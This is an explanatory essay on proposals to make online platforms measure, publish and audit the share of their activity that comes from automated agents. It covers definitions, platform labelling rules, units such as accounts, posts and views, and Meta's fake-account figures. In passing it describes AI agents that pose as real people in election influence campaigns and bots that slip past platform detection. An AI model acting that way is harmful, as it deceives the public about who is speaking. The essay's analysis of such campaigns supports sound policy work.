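# Mandatory disclosure of automated-agent activity on online platforms

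## The proposal and the argument for it

Mandatory disclosure of automated-agent activity is a proposed legal duty for online platforms to measure what share of their activity comes from software rather than people, publish the figure at regular intervals, and submit it to an independent auditor. The idea borrows from the accounts of publicly traded companies, which report their revenue and profit on a fixed schedule and have outside auditors examine the accounts that investors rely on.

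A platform here is an online service where accounts post, react and see each other's content, such as X (Twitter until 2023), Facebook, TikTok or Reddit. An account is a registered profile with its own login. Usually one person holds it, but a company, a campaign or a computer program can hold one too, and one person can hold several. An automated agent is software that acts through an account without a person choosing each action. It may be a simple script that posts a weather warning every morning, or an AI agent, which uses a language model (a system that learns from large amounts of text to produce text of its own) to write original posts and adapt to replies. The automated share is the proportion of a stated quantity, such as accounts, posts or views, that comes from automated agents.

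The duty covers only counting, and other proposals go further. *Protecting Texans from Online Scammers & Fake Accounts* (2025) announces a bill by Texas Senator Nathan Johnson that would make platforms label each bot account. *Macron warns European social media crackdown hasn't gone far enough* (Washington Examiner, 2026) reports that French president Emmanuel Macron wants platforms to block bots altogether. Both measures require platforms to judge individual accounts correctly. But a platform can misjudge many accounts and still produce a roughly accurate total, as long as it knows how often it errs and in which direction.

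### Who has asked for it

Several people have proposed parts of the duty since 2018, when American and British legislators were investigating Russian interference in elections. The nearest forerunner is in *Potential Policy Proposals for Regulation of Social Media and Technology Firms*, a draft white paper from that year by the American senator Mark Warner. Warner suggested a law that would require platforms to identify and curtail inauthentic accounts, meaning accounts with false identities, whether or not software runs them. Platforms would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the regulator of American stock markets, how many such accounts they had identified and what percentage of the user base these made up. Misrepresenting the extent of the problem could then count as a breach of the SEC's disclosure rules or of consumer-protection law. Warner's proposal does not include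 an auditor. It also covers only the accounts that a platform has identified, so a platform that searched less hard would report a lower figure.

In its interim recommendations that same summer, a committee of the British House of Commons said that auditors should scrutinise technology companies' security mechanisms and algorithms just as they scrutinise finances (Wired-Gov, 2018, *Make tech companies liable for use of "harmful and misleading material" on their sites*). The committee also asked the UK's competition regulator to consider an audit of the social media advertising market. It reasoned that a platform that fails to account properly for its fake accounts could be defrauding advertisers, who believe they are buying the attention of real people.

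Five years later, Martin Moore, a researcher at King's College London, made the fullest case for an auditor. In *Fake accounts on social media, epistemic uncertainty* (2023), he examined what the large platforms had told investors about their users and interviewed representatives of Twitter and Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. He found that the companies hedged their estimates heavily and that outsiders could not check them. Facebook put its duplicate and false accounts at about 83 million in 2012 and 448 million in 2020, roughly 16 percent of its users, and warned every year that its estimate rested on a limited sample and on "significant judgment". Twitter gave the same figure, below 5 percent, year after year, and Snap, the owner of Snapchat, gave no figure.

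Moore traces this uncertainty to three causes: companies define a user in different ways, they have asked new users for little more than a name and an email address, and their published numbers are inconsistent. Facebook, for example, acted against an average of 1.3 billion fake accounts per quarter between late 2017 and early 2021. That figure includes accounts that the company found and accounts that users flagged, but not those that went undetected and are still posting. Moore therefore wants an independent external body to audit the accounts on major platforms regularly, in a form that people outside the companies can scrutinise.

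Moore's audit would cover much more than automated agents. He counts a profile as inauthentic unless the person associated with it operates it by hand. Inauthentic profiles therefore include bots, profiles that someone runs manually under a deliberately separate identity, and profiles whose owners have died. He thinks bots are the smaller part of the total. His count would include a paid propagandist who types every post under a false name, but an automated share would not.

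The *Bots Research Act* (2024), a weaker proposal in the U.S. Congress, would have set up a task force under the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer-protection agency, to study within a year what counts as a bot and how widely people use bots.

The most prominent recent call for disclosure is also the least detailed. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026), a policy article by 22 authors in *Science*, discusses influence campaigns in which coordinated AI agents pose as independent people. It lists "publishing audited bot-traffic metrics" among ways to make manipulation less profitable, alongside denying revenue to malicious content and discounting fake engagement when platforms rank posts. The article does not specify what platforms should count, how often, or who should audit the result. Its firmer language about mandates and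 audits applies to systems for detecting coordinated accounts. It also calls for companies to disclose promptly when they flag an account for behaviour that suggests coordination, but these disclosures would cover individual accounts and provide no total.

### Active users and the money that depends on them

Platforms describe their size in active users, meaning accounts that used the service in a given day or month, and they count these users from their own records. Meta tells investors that it calculates its key metrics from internal data on user account activity. Its headline number is an estimate of "daily active people" across its apps, which Meta (2026) put at an average of 3.60 billion for June 2026. Reddit's results for the last quarter of 2025 listed its 121.4 million daily users first, followed by its revenue.

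The number of active accounts on a service can differ from the number of people using it. Suppose 80 people use a service on a given day, ten of them through two accounts each, and software runs ten more accounts. The service then has 100 active accounts and 80 human users, and 10 percent of its accounts are automated. Whether the software counts as a legitimate user depends on the service's rules. As Moore describes them, Facebook's rules required a real person under the name they use in everyday life, while Twitter's allowed automated accounts and let one person hold several accounts, so the ten automated accounts would break Facebook's rules but not Twitter's.

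Advertisers care because they pay to reach people. Twitter earned about 90 percent of its revenue from advertising, according to Elon Musk's lawyers in his 2022 dispute with the company. If an advertisement is shown to software, the advertiser has bought nothing. In *Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra*, Chopra (2020), then a member of the FTC, cited a study for an American advertisers' association which found that up to 35 percent of online impressions (single displays of an advertisement) were fraudulent, at a projected cost of $5.8 billion in 2019. Neither number directly measures what a social media platform owes its advertisers, because advertisers detect many of the false impressions and do not pay for them, and the cost estimate leaves out fraud inside the large closed platforms, where advertisers are least able to verify anything.

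Investors care because user numbers are their main evidence of growth. On 9 July 2018 Twitter's shares fell almost 10 percent before recovering to a loss of 6 percent, after The Washington Post reported that the company had suspended more than 70 million accounts in May and June. Traders feared for the size of the user base, according to *Twitter shares fall on worries about user base* (2018). One day's trading is weak evidence about the long run, but it illustrates an awkward incentive, since shareholders lost money when Twitter did what its critics had demanded.

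### Why market pressure may not suffice

Schroeder and colleagues doubt that the risk of losing users and advertisers will make platforms act against bots. Fake accounts inflate the engagement figures that earn platforms their revenue, so a platform gains by tolerating them. Users frequently cannot tell a sophisticated bot from a person, so they do not know when to leave. Warner made the point about revenue in 2018 and added that a steady supply of new accounts, real or not, lets a company show growth to financial markets.

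Advertisers have more money at stake than users and better tools, but Chopra argues that a handful of platforms dominate the market, leaving many advertisers without the bargaining power to demand accurate, audited data. He also doubts that bots are hard to detect, because the same companies promise advertisers precise targeting based on detailed records of their users' lives and tastes. This argument is weaker than Chopra suggests, since a profile good enough to target ads may not be good enough to identify a program that imitates a shopper. It does support the narrower point that nobody outside the platforms has comparable evidence about who is behind an account, which the case for a disclosure duty relies on.

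Platforms can profit from bots only up to a point. Schroeder and colleagues concede that a mass departure of users would threaten the business, and they expect platforms to intervene before that happens. But they expect platforms to aim for a balance between engagement and stability rather than the removal of fake accounts.

The same authors warn that the state may not do better. Poorly designed mandates, they write, could be "politically weaponized to selectively punish platforms". Officials could enforce them through biased judgements, or write them in a way that stifles new designs such as decentralised networks. Politicians may also dislike an effective rule, since domestic political elites are often among the most prolific sources of misleading material. They propose enforcing compliance through commerce, for example by having app stores and advertising markets drop platforms that fail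 to comply. However, somebody must still decide which platforms have failed, so this changes the penalty but doesn't reduce the risk of bias.

### What changed when language models began to run accounts

Deceptive accounts existed before language models, but running them took a lot of labour. Schroeder and colleagues give the example of the Internet Research Agency, a Russian state-backed operation whose accounts posed as Americans on Twitter in 2016. Just 1 percent of users saw 70 percent of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Simple automation was cheaper, but its output was repetitive, and detectors could look for accounts that behaved too similarly to be independent.

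A language model removes much of the labour and the repetition because it can write each post afresh, in the slang of the community it addresses. Schroeder and colleagues cite research in which people rated machine-written falsehoods as more human-like than those written by humans. Euronews (2025) reported that bots using AI flooded comment sections with posts against the EU before Moldova's parliamentary election of September 2025. The European Partnership for Democracy (EPD), which works on democracy support, describes accounts that went further in the 2026 Hungarian elections, running autonomously with an invented persona and publishing only AI-generated material. These cases establish that such accounts take part in elections, but finding out how common they are requires a count.

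Counting AI agents would be easy if they announced themselves, but most do not. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 agents in use, found no documentation that 21 of them disclose by default that they are AI. Only seven published the stable technical identifiers that let a website verify which agent is visiting. One product, BrowserUse, advertises that it can get past anti-bot systems and browse "like a human". The survey covers openly marketed products, not the tools of covert campaigns, whose operators have far stronger reasons to hide. Readers are also poorly placed to identify bots themselves. In a 2018 Pew Research Center survey that Moore cites, conducted before bots could hold a conversation, only 7 percent of American adults were very confident that they could recognise a bot on social media.

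### The argument in seven premises

The case for the duty can be written out as seven premises and a conclusion.

1. It is possible to define automated-agent activity, so that different people who apply the definition to the same account or post will mostly agree.
2. There is some quantity (accounts, posts, views) of which the automated share is a meaningful number.
3. A platform can estimate that share with known error, which means that it can state a range in which the true value probably lies.
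4. A legal duty modelled on financial reporting would lead platforms to publish honest figures, although they profit from low ones.
5. Outsiders can check the figures without taking the platform's word for them.
6. Regulators and auditors can contain gaming, in which a platform follows the letter of the rule while its figure drifts away from the truth.
7. The figure informs the public about AI-driven manipulation, that is, covert influence that relies on deceiving people about who is speaking or how many agree.

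Conclusion: the law should require platforms to measure the automated share of their activity, publish it regularly and have it audited.

Each premise guards against a different failure. Without an agreed definition, two platforms with identical traffic could truthfully report 2 percent and 20 percent. If the error is unknown, a reader who sees "5 percent" cannot tell whether the real value might be 4 or 30. Checking and gaming need separate premises because an auditor may confirm that a platform followed its own method exactly, even if the platform chose that method because it produces a low number.

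The seven premises leave out possible harms. Warner acknowledged that a duty to identify inauthentic accounts may push platforms towards verifying everybody's identity, and that privacy and human rights groups would oppose this on behalf of people at risk. Schroeder and colleagues similarly note that real-name policies may deter bots but also endanger dissidents and whistleblowers who need anonymity to speak safely. The conclusion therefore also assumes that a platform can produce a good enough figure without identifying its users, or that the figure is worth the loss of anonymity.

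Some people who want the figure don't need all seven premises. An honest, checkable figure would be useful to an advertiser who wants to know whether people see the advertisements, or to an investor who wants to know whether the user base is real, even if it had no connection with any election. A voter in Moldova who wonders whether the neighbours are really as hostile to the EU as they seem also needs the seventh premise.

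## What counts as an automated agent

People counting automated agents on the same platform need a shared definition to get consistent totals. An automated agent acts without a person choosing each action. A post is therefore human if a person considered it and decided to publish it, whatever tools helped to write or deliver it. If the person only set a rule, such as publishing the forecast at seven every morning, the resulting posts are automated. This classification doesn't depend on who owns the account, whether the owner uses a real name, or whether the posts are true, though most other labels for suspicious accounts do.

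### Accounts that resemble automated agents

A false account misrepresents who holds it, a spam account sends unwanted messages in bulk, and a duplicate account belongs to someone who already has one. A person can run any of them by hand. Moore cites an Austrian public relations agency that employed people to post between 80,000 and 100,000 comments a year under false identities, for clients that included state-owned rail and bus companies. The operation was deceptive, but none of it was automated if people typed every comment.

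Meta uses the term coordinated inauthentic behaviour for covert campaigns run through networks of accounts. Under its *Inauthentic Behavior* policy, false identities must be central to the operation, and the operators must use adversarial methods to evade detection or appear authentic. The definition doesn't mention automation, so it can cover accounts run by paid staff but excludes a weather bot that is open about what it is. An earlier version also required that the operators mainly seek to manipulate public debate, and Meta widened the category by dropping that condition.

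An account isn't automated just because it posts text from a language model. A person who asks a chatbot for a paragraph and posts it has still chosen to post it. Repetitive posting isn't a reliable sign of automation either. *On the Internet no-one knows you’re not a bot* (Graham and Carlon, 2026) uses "botting" for repetitive posting on Reddit, whether people do it by hand, with some help from software, or entirely through software. A reviewer who goes by repetition alone would count some people who post by hand as bots.

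Counts of fake accounts are sometimes reported as counts of bots. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410* (2025), an analysis of a bill on bots, said that Meta had acted against 1.4 billion accounts "determined to be bots", but its source was Meta's page on fake accounts. Meta (2026) put fake accounts at about 4 percent of Facebook's daily active people in the third quarter of 2025 and 5 percent in the fourth. These figures can include fake profiles that people operate by hand, and they would miss an AI assistant that acts through its owner's genuine account.

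### Definitions in law and in research

California's BOT Act of 2018 bans the use of undisclosed bots to deceive people into a purchase or a vote. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17940* defines a bot as an automated online account where "all or substantially all of the actions or ..." are not the result of a person. It doesn't put a number on "substantially all", so one reader may draw the line at 80 percent of an account's posts and another at 99. A lawyer's commentary, ABTL (2019), gives the example of a customer-service account on which software handles the first few exchanges before an employee takes over. Many of its messages are automated, but it might not be a bot under the act.

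The phrase "the result of a person" is even harder to interpret, because people write and launch all software. The act also defines "person" to include corporations, so under a literal reading, a bank's chatbot posts are the result of a person, the bank. A court would probably reject a reading that exempts nearly every commercial bot, but anyone counting accounts needs a rule they can apply without a court ruling.

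Legislators tried to revise the 2018 definition in 2025. As introduced, AB 410 would have added accounts whose posts are the result of generative AI. The campaign group Oakland Privacy objected that listing AI output separately from output that is "not the result of a person" seemed to imply that AI is a kind of person. The bill's author then agreed to exempt bots with some human oversight and bots that nobody would mistake for a human. LegiList's *AB 410* summarises the later version, which defined a bot as an account or application that a reasonable person could believe is human and whose posts or actions were substantially all the output of generative AI. A simple script that publishes rainfall figures fits the 2018 definition but would have fallen outside the new one. The bill stopped in committee in August 2025, according to the California Legislature's *AB 410* (2025).

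The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1609* (2026) is narrower and avoids much of the difficulty by regulating a single use. According to CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026), it prohibits large businesses from representing their customer-service chatbots as human. The governor signed the bill in September 2026.

Twitter gave investors a figure for false or spam accounts, a category that excluded well-behaved bots, which Twitter allowed, but included fake profiles run by hand. Moore reports that in 2013 Twitter also stated that 11 percent of active users had applications that contacted its servers for updates "with no user action involved". That number fell to 8.5 percent the next year, stayed there until the report for 2017 and then disappeared. It was a poor measure of automated agents, since the wording would seem to include a person whose phone app refreshed itself. Twitter also left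 unclear whether these users overlapped with the false or spam accounts.

Moore's typology classes bots as social bots and dead people's profiles as digital ghosts. It divides the profiles that people operate by hand into alter egos, whose owners use a real name or a pseudonym, and sybils, which their operators deliberately keep separate from their own identities. The typology separates paid trolls from bots, unlike the figures from Twitter and Meta. But each type describes a whole account, and Moore notes that an account may start out human and later become a bot, or that a person may add automated posts to their own.

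### Platform rules in 2026

X defines automated accounts by how they connect to the platform. X's *About automated account labels* describes them as accounts that perform programmed actions through the X API, the channel that X provides for outside software. X's developer policy requires their operators to switch on an "Automated" label, name themselves in the profile and link the bot to an account that a person manages. X's *Automation rules*, updated in April 2026, forbid automation by any other means, such as a script that operates the website as a person would. A program that breaks this rule is an automated agent, but it doesn't fit X's description of an automated account.

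X's rules let an app act through a person's account with their express consent, so one account can have both human and automated activity. X also requires written approval before anyone runs a bot that generates replies with AI.

Reddit has used a broader test since March 2026. Accounts that use automation in permitted ways now carry an "App" label (Help Net Security, *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity*, 2026). Steve Huffman, Reddit's chief executive, said that a user who sees the label is dealing with "a machine, not a person", according to Social Media Today. But the label could also apply to an account that a person partly controls, such as that of a volunteer moderator who runs a script for repetitive chores but writes every comment in an ordinary browser (PPC Land, 2026). Huffman acknowledged the problem and indicated that Reddit would try to separate fully automated accounts from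 those where a person keeps meaningful control. Reddit also encourages people to use separate accounts for automation and personal activity, which would eliminate mixed accounts without the need to define them.

Meta's *Account Integrity* policy allows the company to ask for more information about an account that someone creates or uses through scripting, unless the scripting goes through authorised routes. It lists compromised accounts as a separate reason to ask. Instagram has introduced an "AI-generated profile" label for profiles that feature a synthetic person, and it shows unlabelled ones to fewer people (Net Influencer, *Instagram to Limit the Reach of Unlabeled AI-Generated Profiles*). Creators who only use AI tools don't need the label, as TechRepublic's *Instagram Cracks Down on AI Influencers That Pretend to Be Real* also reports. So a person who runs a synthetic person's account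 by hand needs the label, but an AI agent that posts under a company logo apparently does not.

### Seven hard cases

The table applies these definitions to seven accounts. All but the hacked one are assumed to follow the platform's other rules. Meta is omitted because its published categories depend on false identity or a synthetic face, and neither shows whether software is acting.

| Case | Software acts without a person choosing | BOT Act | Twitter's false or spam | Moore's type | X's label | Reddit's label |
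|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather bot | Yes | Yes | No | Social bot | Yes | Yes |
| Post that a person writes and schedules | No | No | No | Alter ego | Unclear | Unclear |
| Person approves each AI draft and posts it by hand | No | Probably not | No | Alter ego | No | No |
| AI assistant that replies on its owner's behalf | Yes, for those replies | Depends on their proportion | No | Between alter ego and social bot | Unclear | Unclear |
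| Account that alternates between a person and software | Yes, for the software's posts | Only if software does nearly everything | No | Changes over time | Unclear | Unclear |
| Disclosed brand chatbot | Yes | Probably | No | Social bot | Yes | Yes |
| Hacked human account | Only if the intruder uses software | Only if software does nearly everything | Yes, if it sends spam | Sybil or social bot | No | No |

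The definitions mostly agree about the weather bot, the brand chatbot and the person who approves drafts, apart from Twitter's category, which was never meant to measure automation. They differ on accounts that a person and software share. Suppose a platform has 1,000 active accounts. Software does everything on 20 of them, an AI assistant answers some messages on another 60, and the owners of a further 120 use a scheduling tool. A count that follows the BOT Act gives 2 percent. Adding the accounts with assistants gives 8 percent, and including every account with any automation gives 20 percent.

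Ranking Digital Rights' *F13. Automated software agents (“bots”)*, a standard for judging companies' policies, includes both ends of that range. It repeats the BOT Act's definition, but one of its criteria is whether a platform requires labels on everything produced, spread or operated "with the assistance of a bot", which could include the scheduled posts.

Much of the disagreement goes away if the measurer applies the test to each action rather than to the whole account. When software and the owner take turns posting from an account, only the software's posts count as automated. An intruder's posts on a hacked account count only if software made them. AI drafts that a person approves are still hard to classify. A person who reads drafts one at a time is choosing each post, while a person who releases 500 with one click is not, and someone who approves a draft every two seconds is in between.

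A regulator could settle such cases by convention, for instance by counting a post as human only if a person opened that draft before it was published. The line would be somewhat arbitrary, but two people with the same records could apply it and agree, so the first premise holds in that limited sense. The harder problem is that the platform often won't have the records, because the drafting and approval may happen in software it doesn't run.

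### Four properties instead of one

The word "bot" tends to combine four properties: automated activity, control by AI, lack of disclosure, and deception. Each can occur without the others. A weather script is automated but doesn't use AI. Someone who posts a chatbot's essays manually is using AI without automation. An owner may let an assistant answer messages without disclosing it or intending to mislead anyone. The Austrian commenters deceived people with comments they posted manually, and a labelled bot can still deceive people by posting misleading links.

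A reporting form could list each property on its own line. For every 1,000 posts, a platform might report that software published 120, that 80 of these came from labelled accounts, and that it had traced 15 to deceptive networks. One objection is that a platform cannot observe intent or tell whether a person's text came from a language model.

The objection holds for those two lines, but the other two are easier. The platform has an exact record of which accounts carry a label. It also knows what arrives through its API, and it can estimate other automation, with some error, from signs such as timing and device data. Reddit may ask a suspicious account to prove that a person is behind it, for example with a passkey, which requires a physical action. Such a check is of limited use because whoever passes it can then hand the account back to software.

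AI authorship is much harder to establish. Reddit has declined to police AI-written text across the site and leaves the matter to individual communities. X has a list of AI reply bots it has approved, but it includes only those whose operators asked for approval. *Social Media Bot Policies* (Radivojevic, McAleer and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research that found OpenAI's text classifier unreliable on short texts and on languages other than English, and many social media posts are short.

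Platforms can judge deception, as Meta does when it investigates a network, but they can count only the cases that investigators find. On a workable form, platforms would therefore report labelled accounts as a count, automation as an estimate with a range, and deception as a list of cases. The form would also need an "unknown" option for AI authorship, because a blank or a zero would suggest that the platform knows the answer when it doesn't.

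### Whether declared agents make the others easier to count

A platform can count agents exactly if they identify themselves reliably. The weakest identifier is a name that the software sends with each request to a website, because any other program can copy it. A cryptographic signature is stronger. The operator publishes a public key, the agent signs each request with the matching private key, and the website checks the signature against the public key. HTTP Message Signatures, an internet standard from 2024, defines a common format for these signatures. A valid signature ties a request to whoever holds the private key. A website can infer little from a missing signature, because people's browsers don't normally sign requests either. The labels at X and Reddit apply to accounts, and a missing label is similarly uninformative.

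Declaration makes automated accounts easier to count because it removes the legitimate bots from the accounts that reviewers must examine, leaving fewer ambiguous cases. Where a platform offers an authorised route for automation, any automation outside it breaks the rules, so a reviewer who finds a script operating the website does not need to establish whether its owner meant harm.

A disclosure rule does not make it easier to find bots that pose as people. Suppose 1,000 accounts include 20 labelled bots, 30 harmless unlabelled bots and 50 bots that pose as people. If the rule persuades the operators of the 30 to register, the declared share rises from 2 to 5 percent, while the true automated share stays at 10 percent. The platform learns nothing about the other 50, which matter most. Labelled bots are also a poor sample for training a detector to find hidden bots, because they have no reason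 to hide.

Tight rules on API use may also push some operators to automate without the API. In February 2026, X blocked automated replies through its API unless the original author had mentioned or quoted the replying account (PiunikaWeb, 2026). Nikita Bier, X's head of product, described this as closing "the front door". Replies that people type themselves remain unrestricted, so an operator who still wants to answer strangers automatically has a reason to script the website and pass as a person.

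In 2024, Radivojevic and colleagues created accounts by hand on eight platforms, including X, Facebook, TikTok and Reddit, then used a scripted web browser to log in and publish AI-generated posts. None of the platforms detected and stopped the bots, although several had rules against such automation. The researchers avoided spam, misleading content and contact with other users, so a large or aggressive network might have been easier to detect. A platform that counted only declared agents would have missed all of these accounts.

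## A share of what: accounts, posts, views or traffic

The second premise requires that the automated share of some quantity be meaningful. A platform could measure the automated share of its registered accounts, active accounts, posts, reactions (such as likes and follows), views, or web requests to its servers. These shares can differ tenfold for the same platform on the same day.

### What each unit captures

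Registered accounts include everyone who ever signed up, so people who left years ago lower the automated share. They also include accounts held for later use. Meta (2026) described about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts, mass-produced in Pakistan, which it believed someone was probably storing as "pre-aged inventory". A platform's security team would want to know about such a stockpile, but users won't encounter it until someone activates the accounts.

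Active accounts are the natural unit for investors, but an agent that posts 500 times a day counts the same as one that posts once. The share also depends on the period measured. If 5 million agents run every day and 95 million people visit on any given day, agents make up 5 percent of daily active accounts. If each person visits only every other day, about 190 million people visit over a month, and the agents' monthly share is 2.6 percent.

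The share of posts matters most to moderators and readers. For *Just Another Day on Twitter*, Pfeffer, Matter and colleagues (2023) collected all 375 million tweets from a 24-hour period in September 2022. About 40 million accounts posted them, but 0.44 percent of those accounts produced half. Automated accounts can therefore be a small share of accounts and a large share of posts if they are among the heaviest posters. The researchers did find bot-like behaviour more common among the most active accounts. A platform also needs to decide what counts as a post. Half of the tweets were retweets, a quarter were replies and only 21 percent were original, so the definition could include or exclude a bot that only retweets.

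In the same study, the share of bots depends heavily on which accounts are counted. A detection program gave bot-like scores to nearly 20 percent of the 40 million accounts that tweeted that day, or about 8 million. If 200 million accounts had used Twitter, counting those that only read, the same 8 million would have been 4 percent. A figure of 20 percent from outside researchers and one below 5 percent from the company could therefore both be roughly right. The comparison is still loose, because the program makes mistakes and accounts that don't tweet can be automated too.

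Pfeffer and colleagues could not see accounts that exist only to inflate someone's follower count. Such accounts write nothing, so they appear in a count of reactions but not in a count of posts. Platforms use reactions to decide which posts to show users, so automated likes can make a post that a person wrote more visible.

Views come closest to what people experience. Meta already uses them to measure harmful content, defining "prevalence" as the estimated percentage of views that went to posts breaking a given rule. According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.15–0.16 percent in the last quarter of 2025 to 0.20–0.21 percent in the second quarter of 2026. For fake accounts, Meta instead publishes a share of users, which does not measure how many people saw those accounts' posts.

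### A worked example

Suppose a platform has 100 million active accounts on a given day, and software runs 5 million of them. Each person posts twice a day, gets 100 views per post and reacts to 10 posts a day. Each automated account posts 20 times a day, gets 20 views per post and reacts to 200 posts a day.

| Unit | From people | From automated agents | Automated share | Share if the platform leaves out 4 million detected agents |
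|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active accounts | 95 million | 5 million | 5% | 1.0% |
| Posts | 190 million | 100 million | 34.5% | 9.5% |
| Reactions | 950 million | 1 billion | 51.3% | 17.4% |
| Views, by who wrote the post | 19 billion | 2 billion | 9.5% | 2.1% |

A platform could truthfully tell an investor that 5 percent of it is automated and tell a moderator that more than a third is. The automated share of views is much lower than the automated share of posts because each automated post reaches a fifth as many viewers as other posts.

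The last column shows the share if the platform has detected 4 million of the agents and excludes them from its user count. It then reports 1 million automated accounts among 96 million, or about 1 percent, although the 4 million agents remain on the platform and published 80 million posts that day. If the platform had deleted them instead, the next day's figure of 1 percent would describe what users encounter.

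Leaving out detected agents can be reasonable. An advertiser who doesn't pay for them wants to know how many undetected agents remain among the accounts it does pay to reach. Twitter's mDAU served this purpose by counting only accounts to which the company could show advertising. A user who reads the agents' posts wants the 5 percent figure, which includes the detected ones. The 1 percent figure is misleading when a platform publishes it without saying what it excluded.

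"Share of views" is also ambiguous, because software can view posts as well as write them. Suppose other agents made 1 billion of the 2 billion views of automated posts, and software viewed nothing else. People made the other 20 billion views, of which 1 billion, or 5 percent, were of automated posts. A voter who wants to know how much automated material people see needs that figure, while an advertiser needs the share of advertisement views that came from software.

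### Why removals are not a share

Platforms often publish the number of accounts they removed. *TikTok US shares second-quarter account enforcement data* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that TikTok's American business removed more than 14 million fake accounts in the second quarter of 2026 and prevented the creation of nearly 65 million spam accounts. The combined total is more than five times the removals alone. Facebook leaves blocked sign-ups out of its count, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report*, so the two companies' numbers aren't comparable.

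Even a consistent removal count measures how many accounts pass through, while a share measures how many are present. The two are linked by how long accounts survive:

accounts present = new accounts per day × average days before removal

Facebook removed an average of 1.3 billion fake accounts a quarter up to early 2021, or about 14 million a day. If each account lasted one day, about 14 million would have been present at any time, equal to 0.5 percent of Facebook's roughly 2.8 billion monthly users in 2020. If each lasted ten days, the same number of removals would mean about 140 million were present at any time, or 5 percent.

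Facebook acted against 17.6 billion fake accounts in three and a half years, more than six times its monthly users by Moore's calculation, while its estimate of false accounts stayed at around 5 percent of monthly users. The two figures are compatible. Meta says it often detects fake accounts within minutes of their creation, and an account that lasts a few minutes hardly affects the number present at any one time.

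Changes in removals are just as hard to interpret. PPC Land's *Facebook banned 3.5 billion fake accounts in 2025, VAB analysis finds* (2026) gives yearly totals compiled from Meta's data by VAB, a video advertising trade body whose members compete with Meta for advertisers. Removals fell from 5.80 billion in 2022 to 2.62 billion in 2023, rose to 4.33 billion in 2024 and fell to 3.50 billion in 2025. A fall could mean that fewer people tried to create fake accounts, that Facebook blocked more at sign-up, or that it missed more.

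### Facebook's and Meta's figures up to 2026

Meta's reports under the EU's code of conduct on disinformation give both removals and estimated shares. The figures for the first half of 2025 come from an earlier report, and those for the second half come from *Report March 2026* (2026).

| Quarter of 2025 | Fake accounts Facebook acted against | Estimated fake share | Base of the share |
|---|---|---|---|
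| First | 1 billion | 3% | Monthly active users |
| Second | 687 million | 4% | Monthly active users |
| Third | 692 million | 4% | Daily active people |
| Fourth | 1.1 billion | 5% | Daily active people |

From the first quarter to the second, Meta's removals of fake accounts fell by almost a third while their estimated share of monthly users rose. Meta then began calculating the share from daily people instead of monthly users. The share stayed at 4 percent, but the number of fake accounts may still have changed, because the same accounts can make up quite different shares of the daily and monthly totals.

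Meta (2026) also told a committee of the British Parliament that its systems had found 99.9 percent of the 1.1 billion accounts it acted against in the fourth quarter before any user reported them. Because the percentage covers only those accounts, it would be just as high if Meta had missed another 200 million that nobody reported.

Meta gives investors a different estimate, which covers Facebook, Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp together. Meta's *Annual Report 2024* put the share of daily active people "consisting solely of violating accounts" below 3 percent in the last quarter of 2024. Violating accounts are those Meta believes are meant for uses that break its terms, including bots and spam. Meta's *Form 10-Q* (2026), the filing for the first quarter of 2026, put the share below 5 percent for the last quarter of 2025. Five percent of the 3.58 billion daily active people in December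 2025 would be about 179 million.

Meta's estimate is based on people rather than accounts. Meta tries to work out which accounts belong to the same person and counts that person once. If it connects 50 bots to someone who also has a genuine active account, that person adds nothing to the violating share. If the owner hides the connection well enough, the bots may count as 50 violating people. The estimate therefore depends on both the number of bots and how well Meta matches accounts.

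Meta attributes the increase from 3 to 5 percent to a change in method, which added data signals and gave more weight to recent activity. In the 2024 report, one legitimate account was enough to keep a person out of the violating group, but in the 2026 filing that account must also be active. A person with a working bot and an abandoned profile could therefore move into the violating group without doing anything differently, so a reader can't tell from the two figures whether the problem grew.

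According to VAB, Meta has not published the number of duplicate and false Facebook accounts in its stock-market filings since 2023. Duplicates matter less to investors when a company counts people rather than accounts, but nobody outside Meta can now update the old combined figure of 16 percent.

### Estimates of automated web traffic

The largest published figures for automation concern web traffic. A web request is the message a browser or program sends to a server to fetch a page, image or other data. Imperva, a security company, estimated that automated requests made up 51 percent of web traffic in 2024 and that malicious bots accounted for 37 percent. Cloudflare, which delivers and protects websites, said in 2024 that bots generated about 31 percent of the traffic it handled.

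All three companies sell protection against bots, so they benefit when bots seem numerous and dangerous. They also see traffic across many websites, which few independent researchers can do, so their data is hard to replace. But each company mainly sees the sites it serves. Differences in customers and detection methods could explain much of the gap between 31 and 51 percent, so neither figure is a reliable estimate for the whole web.

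Even an exact measure of automated web traffic would be little help in estimating how many posts on a social platform are automated. Much automated traffic comes from search engines indexing pages, programs that copy prices or text, and attempts to guess passwords. This software can make millions of requests without publishing a comment. Counting requests also distorts comparisons with people, since opening one page in a browser can trigger dozens of requests, while a program that collects only the text may need one.

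Traffic figures can also understate automated posting. An AI agent that writes 20 political comments a day through an ordinary browser makes very few requests, and a detector may mistake it for a person. If a report finds that half of internet traffic is automated, the automated share of a platform's posts could therefore be higher or lower than half.

### The smallest useful set

A useful report would need to give automated agents' share of at least four totals for the same period: active accounts, posts, reactions, and views by people. Investors mainly need the share of accounts. The share of views shows how much automated material reaches an audience, and the share of reactions reveals agents that promote other users' posts without writing any.

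Even when a platform reports views, the share of posts written by automated agents helps explain their share of views. In the worked example, they write a third of all posts but receive only 9.5 percent of views, because few people see each one. A platform where they write 9.5 percent of posts, and their posts get as many views each as other users' posts, would report the same view share. The first platform relies on its ranking system to limit how many people see automated posts, so a change to that system could expose users to far more of them.

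The automated shares of registered accounts and web requests can be left to security teams and engineers. Advertisers would need a further figure, the share of advertisement views that came from software. Reporting it would add little work, because a platform already has to identify automated viewers to calculate views by people.

Platforms should publish each share with its numerator and denominator, both counted before excluding any agents they have detected, and should list the number excluded on a separate line. They can report removals on another line, as long as they say whether the figure includes blocked sign-ups. When a platform changes its base or its method, as Meta did in 2025, it should publish the old and new figures side by side for at least one period, so that readers can tell a change in the platform from a change in the measurement.

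## Estimating the share by sampling and by classifier

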